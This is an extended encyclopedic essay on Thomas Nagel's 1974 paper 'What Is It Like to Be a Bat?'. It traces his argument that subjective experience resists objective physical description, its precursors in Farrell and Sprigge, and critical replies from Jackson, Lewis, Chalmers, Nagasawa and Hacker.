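# Nagel's bat: can we imagine or describe another creature's point of view?

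## Nagel's question and what he meant by it

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, published in *The Philosophical Review* in October 1974, is about the mind-body problem, the question of how thoughts, sensations and feelings relate to the body, and to the brain in particular. Nagel, an American philosopher, argued that consciousness is what makes this problem so hard, and that the theories then in favour either ignored consciousness or got it wrong. Using the bat as his example, he held that a zoologist can learn a great deal about a bat's ears, brain and behaviour and still have no adequate idea of what the bat's experience is like for the bat.

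The bat example became more famous than the argument it served. In the preface to a fiftieth-anniversary reissue, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), Nagel calls the point about the bat "just a subsidiary step" towards his conclusion about mind and body. He says the example came from a country house he had in Pennsylvania in the early 1970s. Bats lived in the woodwork, and now and then one lost its way at dusk and ended up indoors. He found this an "alarming experience of intimate contact with an alien creature", and supposes that the bat felt the same.

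Nagel's conclusion concerned physicalism, the view that mental states and events are physical. Physicalists usually hoped to defend it by reduction, showing that one kind of thing is really another, as chemists showed that water is H2O. Several philosophers proposed to do this for the mind by analysing mental states through their causal roles. Pain, for example, would be whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically leads to avoidance. Nagel objected that such an analysis could also be true of a robot that behaved like a person but felt nothing. He added in a note that such a robot might be impossible, but that nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. He thought nobody yet had any conception of how physicalism could be true, though he did not conclude that it is false. His reason was that an objective description, one that can be understood from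 many points of view, seems to leave out what an experience is like for the one who has it.

### Why a bat

Most bats find their way and their prey by echolocation. The bat makes a rapid series of shrieks, mostly too high for humans to hear, and listens for the echoes from objects within range. Its brain matches the outgoing calls with the returning echoes. The delay between them gives the distance. Sound travels about 340 metres in a second, so the echo from a moth one metre away arrives about six thousandths of a second after the call. A shift in pitch between call and echo gives information about movement. Bats can discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture with a precision Nagel compares to that of human sight. The zoologist Donald Griffin discovered echolocation with Robert Galambos, and Gross's memoir *Donald R. Griffin* (2005) describes what they found as "a new and unique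 sensory world".

Nagel needed an animal whose experience his readers would readily accept but be unable to imagine. Bats are mammals, and he thought it no more doubtful that they have experience than that mice or whales do. Their sonar, though, does not work like any human sense, and he saw no reason to suppose that it is subjectively like anything people can experience or imagine. He chose bats over wasps or flounders because the further an animal is from mammals, the more people doubt that it has any experience at all. A dog would have been too familiar, since plenty of owners think they already have a fair idea of what its experience is like.

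### "Something it is like"

Nagel holds that an organism is conscious exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism". He means something it is like *for the organism*, and he calls this the subjective character of experience. The criterion does not require intelligence or speech. An animal can have experiences without having language or any beliefs about those experiences. A stone presumably does not meet the criterion, because there is nothing it is like to be a stone.

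In his sixth note, Nagel explains that "what it is like" means "how it is for the subject himself", not "what (in our experience) it resembles". The word "like" can mislead because someone who asks what it is like to eat snails usually wants a comparison, such as "a bit like mussels". A person who says that sonar must be like seeing with one's ears has also offered a comparison, which may be helpful but does not yet say how sonar is for the bat.

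The word "for" matters as much. We can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths at dusk and spending the day upside down in an attic. Nagel says that, so far as he can imagine this, it tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat behaves, whereas he wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

We can ask whether there is anything it is like to be a bat, what it is like, and whether humans can even conceive what it is like. Conceiving it means forming an idea of it that could turn out right or wrong.

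Nagel spends almost no time on whether bats have experience. He assumes that his readers believe they do, and supports this by noting that bats are mammals. He thinks people can reasonably describe bat sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and can credit bats with some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But these are general types of experience, and he thinks each such experience also has a specific subjective character, of which we have no more than a "schematic conception".

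Nagel is concerned with how we conceive of the bat's experience, and his eighth note leaves little doubt of this. He writes there that even to form a conception of that experience, one must take up the bat's point of view. He adds that his point is "not that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat", since he is not raising a problem about knowledge. Conceiving comes before knowing, because nobody can know what an experience is like without first having some idea of it.

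An everyday example may help to distinguish being wrong about an experience from being unable to conceive of it. A woman hears her friend sipping from a cup in the next room and thinks he is tasting coffee, when he is drinking tea. She does not know what his experience is like, but she knows how both drinks taste, and a glance into the cup would correct her mistake. Someone who had never tasted anything could look into the cup and see that it held tea, but he would still have no idea how tea tastes. Nagel thinks that people are in roughly this second position with bat sonar, at least as long as they can think about what an experience is like only by imagining it.

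Running the questions together also encourages a bad inference, from "we cannot conceive it" to "there is nothing there to conceive". Nagel replies by imagining intelligent Martians who try to form a conception of human experience and fail because their minds are built too differently. They might conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. We know that they would be mistaken, because we know what it is like to be us. The example is a good reply to the inference, but it gives no independent reason to think that bats have rich experiences, or any at all. Nagel still relies on his initial assumption for that.

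### Points of view that subjects can share

Nagel says that the point of view we take up in conceiving an experience "is a type", which many subjects can occupy. Whether they occupy it depends on the kinds of experience they are able to have. He says explicitly that he does not mean the privacy of experience, the fact that nobody else can have my headache. One person can therefore know, and say, what the quality of another's experience is, and Nagel grants that in this sense facts about experience are "perfectly objective". They are subjective in that the speaker has to be sufficiently similar to the other person to understand the ascription "in the first person as well as in the third".

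Understanding another creature's experience depends on similarity to it, and both come in degrees. In his eighth note, Nagel places other people and other species along a continuum. He says that we understand even other people only partially, and that we may still partly understand very different animals, though to a lesser degree. He mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by the echoes of vocal clicks or cane taps. Someone who knew what that was like might, by extension, imagine roughly what a bat's far more refined sonar is like. Nagel concedes more here than in the body of the paper, where he writes that the specific character of bat experience is "beyond our ability to conceive". The two passages are consistent if a partial grasp of the bat's point of view lets us form a rough conception of its experience but not a detailed one.

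The bat is a vivid example of a difficulty that can also arise between two people. Nagel says that he cannot access the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and that this person presumably cannot access his, although each can believe that the other's experience has its own subjective character.

This example raises the question, which Nagel leaves open, of how alike two subjects must be to share a point of view. If all human beings share one, Nagel should be able to conceive of the deaf and blind person's experience. If that person doesn't share it, then perhaps neither does a neighbour born without a sense of smell, nor anyone with an unusual palate, until no two people share a point of view and experience is again private to each individual, an idea Nagel had set aside. His best answer is the continuum, which means treating "sharing a point of view" as a matter of degree and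 giving up on any sharp line between the experiences a person can conceive and those she cannot.

### Farrell and Sprigge

Both the bat and the phrase "what it is like to be" predate Nagel's 1974 paper. The philosopher B. A. Farrell had asked what it would be like to be a bat in "Experience", a paper of 1950, and Gökel (2020), in *Nagel'ın Düşüncesinin Öncüleri* ("Precursors of Nagel's Thought"), reconstructs the reasoning that led him to the question. Farrell was responding to psychologists who worried that even a complete record of what a subject says and does when shown a red patch would leave out his experience of it. He replied that experience is "featureless". He argued that anything the subject picks out is a feature of the patch or of his own bodily response to it, so there is nothing left for psychology to miss.

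Farrell then tested this against a Martian with a kind of radio sense. Even if we knew every response the Martian makes or could make, it seems we would still wonder what it is like to be one, much as we wonder what it is like to be an opium smoker, or to be a bat and hear as a bat does. Farrell answered that we can find out what it is like to be an opium smoker by taking up opium. In his view this adds nothing to science, because it only lets the new smoker make certain observations for himself. A witch's spell might even let us find out what it is like to be a bat. In the Martian's case, however, people want knowledge "at first hand" that nobody could ever put into words, and Farrell thought this made no sense. Knowing something at first hand ordinarily contrasts with learning it from somebody else. If learning it from somebody else is logically impossible, there is no such contrast, and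 he concluded that the phrase then describes no special kind of knowledge.

Farrell and Nagel thus start from the same stubborn curiosity, but Farrell thinks it is a muddle that careful attention to words will clear up, while Nagel takes it as a sign that there is a fact we have not grasped. Nagel is not troubled by the objection that we could never put this fact into words, because he sees no reason why every fact should be expressible in a human language.

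Timothy Sprigge came closer to Nagel's later formula. His "Final Causes" (1971) is about explanation by purposes, which he thought must ultimately refer to a conscious being. In a passage that Seager quotes in *The Importance of Subjectivity*, Sprigge defines consciousness as what one characterises in trying to say "what it is like or might be like to be a certain object". He distinguished this from any question about the object's behaviour or inner mechanism. In an example that Gökel reports, a psychologist may know very well what psychopaths are like but have no idea what it is like to be one. Sprigge also remarked that there is no sure way to check whether one has imagined another's conscious state correctly, though the attempt may well be more or less right. His difficulty is therefore knowing whether we have imagined the state correctly, while Nagel's is imagining it at all. Sprigge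 also differed from Nagel in holding that consciousness is by its nature non-material.

Nagel acknowledged Sprigge and Farrell in a note to *The View from Nowhere* (1986), as McHenry (2010) records in *Sprigge's Ontology of Consciousness*. He repeats the acknowledgement in the 2024 preface, where he says that when he wrote the paper he had not read Sprigge and had forgotten Farrell.

### What Nagel did not say

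Readers often credit Nagel with a much simpler thesis. According to a notice in the *Australian Book Review*, he concluded that we could never know what it is like to belong to another species, and that the inner lives of animals are "ultimately inaccessible to us". A similar reading appears among specialists. In her biographical work on Griffin, Ristau (2024) lists Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science among the inhibiting assumptions Griffin faced in his work on animal minds.

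Nagel answered Ristau in the same journal, *Animal Sentience*. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, he writes that she "seriously misrepresents" him by crediting him with the view that a bat's experience is wholly unknowable to humans. He accepts that biological differences limit what we can know, but says the discoveries she describes about bats and other animals are "precisely of the kind I envisioned" when he proposed an objective phenomenology, a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. His history with Griffin makes the charge even odder. While visiting Rockefeller University in 1973–74, Nagel talked at length with Griffin about animal consciousness and biologists' reluctance to discuss it. According to Nagel, those talks persuaded Griffin that the subject was important and neglected, and led him to write *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976).

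In the 2024 preface, Nagel rejects a broader version of the mistake, the view that consciousness lies beyond scientific understanding altogether. The physical sciences base their theories of external reality on observations that different observers can share. Nagel wants science to expand beyond such theories to include consciousness.

His own wording partly explains the misreading. In the same preface he describes what it was like for the bat as something "we didn't and couldn't know", which sounds very much like the thesis he disowns. The eighth note suggests a way to reconcile the two. Someone who cannot fully conceive an experience cannot fully know what it is like, so his view does imply a limit on knowledge, but only as far as the limit on conceiving extends. People may find out what kinds of experience bats have and a good deal about how those experiences are organised, but he thinks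 imagination cannot give them the specific character of sonar as the bat experiences it.

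## The argument that subjective character resists objective description

The trouble people have in imagining sonar is a fact about people, and it does not settle whether a bat's experience is a physical process. Nagel needed further steps to get from the bat to physicalism. He did not number them, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. Only a creature able to take up the point of view of an experience can grasp what that experience is like.
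2. Creatures with very different points of view can grasp the same physical facts.
3. Scientists who reduce something to the physical reach its real nature by dropping any particular viewpoint on it.
4. Anyone who drops the viewpoint of an experience drops the experience itself.

He concluded that we have no conception of how an experience could be a physical process.

The bat illustrates premise 1. It also illustrates premise 2, because zoologists meet no comparable obstacle when they study the bat's brain. Nagel adds that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about human brains than we ever will. The other two premises concern reduction. Nagel holds that a description becomes more objective the less it depends on a specifically human viewpoint. He suggests thinking of objectivity as a direction in which understanding can travel, without assuming that anyone could reach a completely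 objective description.

The argument does not depend on any particular definition of consciousness. McGinn points out in a short essay, *On "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"*, that Nagel could have left out the word "consciousness". Nagel needs only the claim that nobody can grasp the concept of a sensation without sharing the sensation, whereas physical concepts have no such condition.

### The Martian and the lightning

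Suppose a Martian scientist has no sight and no idea what seeing is. With the right instruments, he can still measure the charge that builds up in a cloud and the current that runs to the ground, and he can come to understand lightning as well as any human physicist does. According to Nagel, he can do this even though he will never understand the human concept of lightning, which is bound up with how the flash looks. Creatures with eyes see lightning as a flash, but the lightning itself is, in Nagel's words, "observable from the point of view but external to it", so other creatures can come to understand it in other ways.

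Human physicists also leave the look of the flash out of their account of lightning. They can do so because they treat that look as an effect of lightning on human observers. This assigns the look to the observer's mind without explaining it.

The Martian might next try to explain how the flash looks to a woman watching the storm. He follows the light to her retina and the signals through her brain, and he predicts that she will flinch. If he proceeds as he did with the storm, he will set aside how the flash looks to her as a mere effect on a human observer. But that effect is what he set out to explain. Nagel writes that, with experience, the idea of "moving from appearance to reality seems to make no sense".

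Nagel traces this problem to reductions that worked. When physicists discovered that sound is a wave in air or some other medium, they left the hearer's viewpoint behind without reducing it. Such successes are poor evidence that the same method will work on the mind, because scientists achieved them partly by assigning to the mind whatever they left out.

Sundström (2002) observes in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism* that the lightning case also shows that premise 1 is not enough on its own. The Martian cannot grasp how lightning looks, yet he can give a complete physical account of it. So Nagel needs more than the claim that some creatures cannot grasp what an experience is like. He must also hold that what it is like is essential to the experience, whereas the look of the flash is not essential to lightning. Sundström finds both claims in Nagel's paper, but complains that Nagel uses the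 same phrases, "subjective" and "connected with a single point of view", for each.

### The caterpillar in the safe

Nagel says it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism is false, because philosophers' faulty analyses of the mind prove nothing about whether the mind is physical. He calls physicalism "a position we cannot understand".

Nagel thinks that we don't yet understand how mental events could be physical events. A physicalist may reply that the claim is perfectly clear, because everyone knows what "are" means. But when someone tells us that X is Y, we usually also have a rough idea, drawn from background theory, of how the two terms could refer to the same thing. Children learn that all matter is really energy, but most of them never form a conception of what makes this true. If a Greek philosopher before Socrates had said this, his hearers would have had no theory with which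 to make sense of it. Nagel thinks that we are in the same position with physicalism.

We might have evidence that a claim is true without understanding how it could be true. Nagel imagines that someone who has never heard of metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and, weeks later, opens it to find a butterfly. If he knows that the safe stayed shut, he has reason to believe that the butterfly is, or once was, the caterpillar, though he has no idea in what sense this could be so. For all he knows, the caterpillar contained a tiny winged parasite that ate it and grew into the butterfly.

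Nagel thinks we may be in this man's position. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that mental events must have physical descriptions if they have physical causes and effects. Davidson's argument covered thoughts and intentions, but Nagel believes we also have some reason to think sensations are physical processes. Everything the man has observed fits the parasite story as well as it fits metamorphosis. Similarly, the known links between brain and experience fit physicalism, but they also fit views on which brain processes and experiences are distinct and merely occur together.

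### How Jackson's argument differs

According to Nagasawa (2003), in *Thomas vs. Thomas*, many philosophers treat Nagel's argument as the same as Frank Jackson's famous one, and some even speak of a "Nagel-Jackson Knowledge Argument". In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) used two stories to argue against physicalism, which he took to be the thesis that all correct information is physical information.

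In one of Jackson's two stories, a man called Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. If someone blindfolds him, shuffles the tomatoes and then removes the blindfold, he sorts them into the same two groups again. He sees two colours where everyone else sees one, and they differ for him as much as yellow differs from blue. Scientists can find out everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. In the other story, Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything physical there is to know about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns something. Jackson concluded that there was more to know than the physical information she already had.

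Jackson insisted that this was not Nagel's argument. He was complaining that we lack a fact about Fred's experience, not that we cannot know what it is like to be Fred. Some of what Fred knows about himself he can express only as "it is I myself who sees this", and nobody else could ever know that about him, whether or not physicalism is true. Jackson also read Nagel as raising a problem about extrapolation. Someone who knows a few shades of blue can work out what another shade would be like, but bats are too unlike us for us to work out their experience in this way. Jackson could not see why this should worry a physicalist, since physicalism involves no special claims about how well human beings can imagine things.

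The remark about Fred does not apply to Nagel, who had expressly set aside whatever only one individual can access. He was asking about the character of sonar experience, which bats share. The point about extrapolation is fair to the pages on the bat, but those pages support only premise 1, and the case against current forms of physicalism rests mainly on premises 3 and 4. Jackson partly concedes this in a note, where he says that by the end of the paper Nagel is objecting less to physicalism than to all existing theories of mind, including those that accept non-physical qualities, for ignoring points of view.

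A better contrast is that Jackson claimed to refute physicalism and Nagel did not. Mary's ignorance also differs from ours about the bat. She has ordinary human eyes and a human brain, so she is already the type of subject that can see red, and she only has to leave her room to learn what seeing it is like.

Jackson later changed his mind about the knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that it fails because one could in principle deduce the redness of our reds from enough information about the physical nature of our world. Nagel would presumably ask for an explanation of how that deduction works.

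### Pressure on the premises

Nagel's claim that dropping the viewpoint means dropping the experience has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, an experience has no nature beyond what it is like. But Nagel also says in a note that whatever is physical has to be objective, so this reading would imply that experiences are not physical, which is more than he concludes. On the weak reading, what an experience is like is essential to it, so an account that omits this is incomplete, though the experience may also have an objective side. Only the weak reading fits his conclusion. He leaves open whether experiences have an objective character, and says that philosophers have done very little work on the question.

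Sundström shows how a physicalist can resist the strong reading. If experiences are states of the brain, then a surgeon who looks at the right part of a brain is looking at an experience. She may not realise it, just as someone can look at liquid iron without knowing what it is. Nagel had remarked that an observer would find no trace in the brain of the quality of seeing the *Mona Lisa*, and that even if he found a tiny picture of it there, he would have no reason to identify it with the experience. Sundström replies that a text about a pink pig does not have to be pink, and an experience of the *Mona Lisa* could likewise be a state of something grey and sticky. This is a good reason not to expect a brain state to resemble what the person sees. But it does not help the surgeon learn what the experience is like, so it does not refute the weak reading.

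In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, the philosopher David Lewis (1983) agrees that pain is a feeling. He had argued in the original paper that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are the same thing. He concludes that if a state's causal role makes it pain, a theory of that role is already a complete theory of how pain feels. This argument works only for someone who accepts the causal analysis of pain. Nagel rejects that analysis, again because a robot could have states with the same causal roles and feel nothing. In later work he replaces the robot with what philosophers call a zombie, a being physically just like one of us but with no inner life. Lewis and Nagel disagree about what the concept of pain contains, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

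Premise 3 describes how reduction has worked so far. Nagel allows that someone may devise a new form of reduction for the mind, though he places it in "the distant intellectual future". He can therefore speak only of what we can conceive at present.

Premise 1 also needs some softening, since Nagel grants that understanding comes in degrees and hopes for an objective phenomenology. Sundström suggests that a physicalist could go much further and hold that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it is an experience of. On this view, seeing green differs from seeing yellow because green differs from yellow. A zoologist who found out everything that a bat's experience represents would then have everything she needed to understand it. She could not put herself into the bat's state, but people can fully describe how leopards run without being able to run that way themselves.

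One apparent counter-example is that a square looks different from how it feels, though the shape is the same. Sundström answers that the eye also takes in colour and the hand also feels pressure, so the two experiences are not of exactly the same things. Blindsight is a harder case for the view. Some people with brain damage deny that they see anything in part of the visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they say with surprising accuracy where things are and how they move. They perceive these features, but it seems there is nothing it is like for them to do so. So being of something cannot be what makes an experience like something to have. Sundström admits that physicalists' replies are least convincing here.

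### Is knowing what it is like a skill?

Another reply to the argument is that the grasp premise 1 describes is a set of abilities. Lewis credits this reply to Laurence Nemirow, who developed it in a 1979 dissertation and gave a short version in a 1980 review of Nagel's *Mortal Questions*. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, does not know what it is like, and no amount of physiology will teach him. Lewis accepts this, but he thinks the man lacks abilities rather than information. The man cannot recognise the taste, imagine it, or predict by imagining it whether he would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), which grew out of a talk he gave in Melbourne in 1981, Lewis identifies knowing what an experience is like with the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it.

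Lewis illustrates the idea with a machine that does two jobs. One part stores information and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown, and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine need not be able to make a template from a description. If it has a full description of a pattern it has never been shown, it lacks an ability but not information about the pattern. Lewis suggests that we "might be rather like that."

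On this view, a zoologist who knew all the physical facts about sonar would be missing no facts, only some of a bat's abilities. Premise 1 would be true, but it would not show that the physical account leaves out any facts. A theory of swimming can likewise be complete even if reading it doesn't enable anyone to swim.

*Knowing What It Is Like* (Cath 2024) reviews the objections, including one from Earl Conee, who supposes that Mary has no visual imagination. Conee says that while she looks at her first tomato, she knows what seeing red is like, though she has none of the abilities on Lewis's list. Nemirow replies that if Mary lacks imagination, she may lack this knowledge too. This reply seems to me too quick to settle the matter, because the abilities and the knowledge could normally go together without being the same thing.

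A better objection starts from what Mary might say when she leaves the room: that she had long wondered how red looks and has now found out. Cath points out that people wonder about questions, so what Mary now knows is an answer to one. But "what it is like" can also refer to a feeling, as when someone hates what it is like to have a toothache. Lewis could say that his account covers only knowledge of the feeling, but Mary seems to have gained an answer as well. Sam Coleman, in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, adds that even if learning what red is like is the same as gaining some abilities, one might still have to learn new facts to gain them.

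Lewis has a reply. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that almost everyone misses what Lewis means by "information" and takes him to deny that Mary gains any factual knowledge. In the 1983 postscript, Lewis ties information to ruling out possibilities that were still open. Mary could learn an answer without ruling out any possibility if the answer is a fact she already knew in other terms. But then the reply depends on the idea that she can know one fact in two ways, rather than on the abilities.

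### One fact under two concepts

In her room, Mary could already think of the experience of red as a certain state of the brain. Many physicalists think that having the experience gives her a phenomenal concept, which lets her think of that same state in terms of what it is like. On this view, her discovery is something like that of a sailor who knows the evening star and the morning star and then learns that they are the same planet. He learns something new without discovering another planet.

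David Chalmers describes the general strategy in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. Its defenders accept that there is an explanatory gap, but they locate it between our concepts of physical processes and our concepts of consciousness, not between the processes and consciousness themselves. If they are right, premises 1 and 2 can both be true without undermining physicalism. Only a creature with sonar can form the phenomenal concept of a sonar experience, but any creature able to study bats scientifically can think of the same experience in physical terms. On this view, a zoologist who sets aside the bat's viewpoint gives up one way of thinking about the experience but can still describe the experience itself.

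Nagel gave part of this reply himself, in his eleventh note. To imagine a brain state, we put ourselves in a state like that of perceiving it. To imagine a pain, we put ourselves in a state that resembles the pain. Because we can imagine either without the other, it will seem to us that the pain could occur without the brain state, even if the two are necessarily connected. Doggett and Stoljar note in *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* that Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin have since elaborated and defended this idea.

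Chalmers thinks that every version of the phenomenal concept strategy faces a dilemma. The strategy explains the gap by some special feature of our minds, and he asks whether a zombie would have that feature. If we can conceive of a zombie without it, physics has not explained the feature, and a new gap replaces the old one. If a zombie must have it, the feature cannot explain our situation, because the zombie has it and still does not know what anything is like. Carruthers and Veillet defend the strategy in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, arguing that however much physical information people have, they will always be able to think that *this* feeling might have been absent, and that this ability is compatible with physicalism. Murillo-Lara's *Leaving the Dream Behind* (2023) attacks the second half of the dilemma, arguing that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies could not share our situation.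 A physicalist could say, for instance, that a zombie's concepts work just as ours do but have no experience to refer to.

The dilemma therefore does not refute the strategy, but the strategy explains less than Nagel asked for. Although an astronomer can show the sailor how a single planet appears at dusk in some months and at dawn in others, nobody can yet show how a single state is both a pattern of firing neurons and the taste of Vegemite. The two-concepts reply explains why the connection would look accidental even if it were necessary, but not why that brain state feels the way it does. Nagel says in the same note that he finds such a necessary connection incomprehensible without further explanation.

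### From limits on understanding to limits on theory

Nagasawa reconstructs an argument against physicalism based on the bat example. According to the argument, if physicalism is true, anyone who knows everything physical about bats knows everything about bats, including what it is like to be one. But a human being cannot know what it is like to be a bat, so physicalism is false.

Nagasawa bases his objection on Thomas Aquinas. God cannot draw a square circle, but Aquinas held that this does not count against God's omnipotence, because there is no such task to perform. Nagasawa argues that, on Nagel's premises, it is just as impossible to be human and know what it is like for a bat to be a bat, so people's failure to do this should not count against physicalism.

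Gorman, in *Nagasawa vs. Nagel*, replies that this depends on what one has claimed. A pianist who boasts that he can play any piece with one hand tied behind his back can't defend the boast by saying that nobody could play Beethoven's "Pathétique" sonata that way. Similarly, if physicalism implies that a human being could know everything about bats, then the impossibility of knowing everything about them counts against physicalism.

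Gorman is right about the logic, but physicalists do not have to make the promise. Physicalism is a view about what mental states are, not about who can understand them. A physical theory of bats could be true and complete even if no human could use it to imagine sonar. Nagel could hardly object, since he believes some facts are beyond the reach of human concepts. A limit on human understanding therefore does not imply that physicalism is false.

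Nagel's own conclusion requires much less. He argues that because no known form of reduction captures subjective character, we do not see how physicalism could be true. That step is sound, but he goes too far when he calls physicalism a position we cannot understand. The man with the safe understands the claim that the butterfly was once the caterpillar. He has evidence for it and can see that the parasite story would make it false, but he does not know how a caterpillar could turn into a butterfly. Likewise, we understand physicalism well enough to argue about it, but we lack an account of how it could be true.

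### A single nature, mental and physical

In an essay that accompanies the 2024 reissue, Nagel suggests what such an account might look like. He suspects that a conscious state and its basis in the brain are "inseparable aspects" of one thing, for which we do not yet have a concept. Thirst, for example, would be a single state that feels a certain way from the inside and is physiological from the outside. These two aspects would be necessarily connected, just as the temperature and pressure of a gas at constant volume are connected because both depend on the motion of the gas's molecules. He calls this "pure speculation". If scientists could explain equally well in purely physical terms how dehydration leads an animal to drink, he thinks we would have no sufficient reason to prefer his view to the view that experience is a separate product of the brain.

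## Whether "What is it like to be a bat?" is a meaningful question

Nagel, Jackson and Lewis disagree about how serious a problem the bat poses for physicalism, but all three assume that it is meaningful to ask what an experience is like. P. M. S. Hacker, an Oxford philosopher and Wittgenstein scholar, thinks Nagel's question is confused. In *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, Hacker (2002) argues that Nagel's formula breaks the rules of ordinary English, and that the mystery disappears once we correct the grammar. Someone who accepts the question as meaningful can still doubt that it could have an answer no human can conceive, and Donald Davidson's work on language provides an argument for that doubt.

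### Hacker's soldier, doctor and bat

Hacker begins with an ordinary question about experience. If a man regains his sight after years of blindness, a friend may ask him how it feels to see again, and he may answer that it is wonderful, or very strange. Hacker thinks the friend is asking about the man's attitude to seeing. He interprets "What is it like to V?", where "V" stands for a verb of experience such as "see" or "dance", in the same way, as a question about someone's attitude to the experience. The question always has an answer for pains, which are by definition disagreeable, but not for most experiences. Someone who walks down a street and sees a lamp post and then a postbox has two different experiences, because the objects are different. But Hacker denies that the experiences felt either different or the same, since neither called up any response in the walker.

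Hacker treats roses and lilac similarly. A person might truthfully call both smells delightful, so delight can't distinguish smelling one from smelling the other. The difference lies in the scents, which belong to the flowers. He thinks that philosophers who attach a special "feel" to every experience have mistaken qualities of what we perceive for qualities of our perceiving it. In his later essay *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, he adds that a bang is loud but hearing it is not, though hearing it may be frightening.

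Hacker's next point concerns the word "like". A woman who has won a race may say "It was wonderful", but not "It was like wonderful". According to Hacker, we can infer that there was something that it *was* for her to win, namely wonderful, but not that there was something that it was *like* for her to win. He reserves that form of words for comparisons. If skiing is like flying, for example, there is something that skiing is like. Nagel, however, said he was not making a comparison. Hacker concludes that Nagel's phrase mixes the grammar of a comparison with the grammar of a question about attitude, and that the result is nonsense.

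Hacker then turns from having an experience to being a certain kind of creature. "What is it like to be a soldier?" is a good question, and a soldier can answer it by describing the duties, dangers and satisfactions of the job. We can also ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier. Hacker says this question contrasts women with men, and being a soldier with being something else a woman might be. But in "What is it like for a doctor to be a doctor?", the words "for a doctor" don't set anyone apart, because only doctors are doctors, so they add nothing to "What is it like to be a doctor?"

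"What is it like for a bat to be a bat?" repeats the noun in this way, and Hacker thinks it also lacks both contrasts. A doctor can give up medicine, but a bat that stopped being a bat would stop existing, and nothing else could be a bat in its place. He rejects "what it is like for me to be me" on similar grounds, since he thinks nobody could have been someone else. He thinks the bat question can at most be a request to describe a bat's life. Answering it requires being well informed about bats, but not being a bat or resembling one. In the later essay, Hacker says that "any decent zoologist" who studies bats could do it, and calls his own arguments "watertight".

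Dupré, in *Hard and Easy Questions about Consciousness*, defends Hacker and suggests why the question appeals to people anyway. He thinks they are partly trying to imagine being a bat themselves. Kafka's Gregor Samsa wakes up with a shell and six legs, but he still thinks and feels much as he did before. No real cockroach remembers being human the day before. If people ask instead what it is like for the bat, Dupré thinks even a talking bat couldn't give them what they want. It might tell them how wonderful it is to swoop on mosquitoes, but that would be no more mysterious than a soldier saying how proud he is to serve. Dupré argues that anything the bat could say and we could understand would be objectively describable, and so would not be the subjective something the questioner wanted.

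### Does the "like" have to go?

Nagel explained "what it is like" as how it is for the subject, which suggests he never meant a comparison. Hacker quotes this explanation and thinks that if Nagel is not comparing anything, he should not keep the word "like". But Nagel can use his explanation to avoid this objection, by dropping the phrase and asking how it is for the bat when an echo comes back from a moth.

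Nagel may not need the way out. If someone asks what Dick Cheney, the former American vice-president, is like, we can answer "secretive" but not "like secretive". So far this fits Hacker's pattern. But we can also say "There's something Cheney is like", and "There's something Cheney is" doesn't express the same thought. Hellie (2007), in *‘There’s something it’s like’ and the Structure of Consciousness*, uses this example to argue that "like that" stands in for a description such as "secretive", much as "him" stands in for a name. The "like" appears in the question and the generalisation but not in the answer, and Hellie admits that he can't explain why.

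Hellie was arguing with the philosopher Eric Lormand, but his example also counts against Hacker. Anyone who insists that the "like" must drop out of the generalisation because it drops out of the answer must also reject "There's something Cheney is like", which may be a little clumsy but is easy to understand. Hellie also cites the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which treats "What is he like?" as an idiom meaning "What sort of a man is he?" We can't expect to work out the meaning of an idiom, such as "kick the bucket", from its separate words.

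Some philosophers think that "like" does mean "resembles" here. Gaskin (2019), in *A defence of the resemblance meaning of 'What it's like'*, argues for this against what he describes as a consensus. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, think that the two sides needn't disagree, because "resembles" has two readings. "Alice resembles a member of the basketball team" may mean that she resembles a particular player. But it could also be true if the team had no members left, so long as Alice had features typical of basketball players, such as great height. On this second reading, a toothache can resemble something just by having certain properties, without there being some other thing that it resembles. If this is right, Nagel could use "like" in its ordinary sense without comparing the bat's experience with any other.

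### The creature affected

Hacker's objection to the repeated noun is harder to meet, but looking at the word "for" helps. In "The Explanatory Stopgap" (2004), Lormand argued that this word can have two functions in sentences about what something is like. In Hellie's example, John chews a cucumber so loudly that he disturbs Bill. There is then something it is like *for Bill* for John to eat a cucumber. The first "for" identifies the person who has the experience, and the second identifies the person who eats. When we talk about a person's experience of his own actions, these are the same person, and we usually say "for" only once.

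Lormand drew a much bolder conclusion from the grammar. He took "for" to mean "in the presence or sight of", and "like" to express how something appears in perception. On this reading, if there is something that an experience is like for its subject, the subject perceives the experience. The disputed theory that we are conscious of our own mental states through an inner sense would then be true by definition. Lormand relied on the *Oxford English Dictionary* for this meaning of "for". Hellie checked the entry and found only two examples, one from *Beowulf* and one from a religious text of 1175. He accepts that "for" has two functions, but not that it implies an inner sense.

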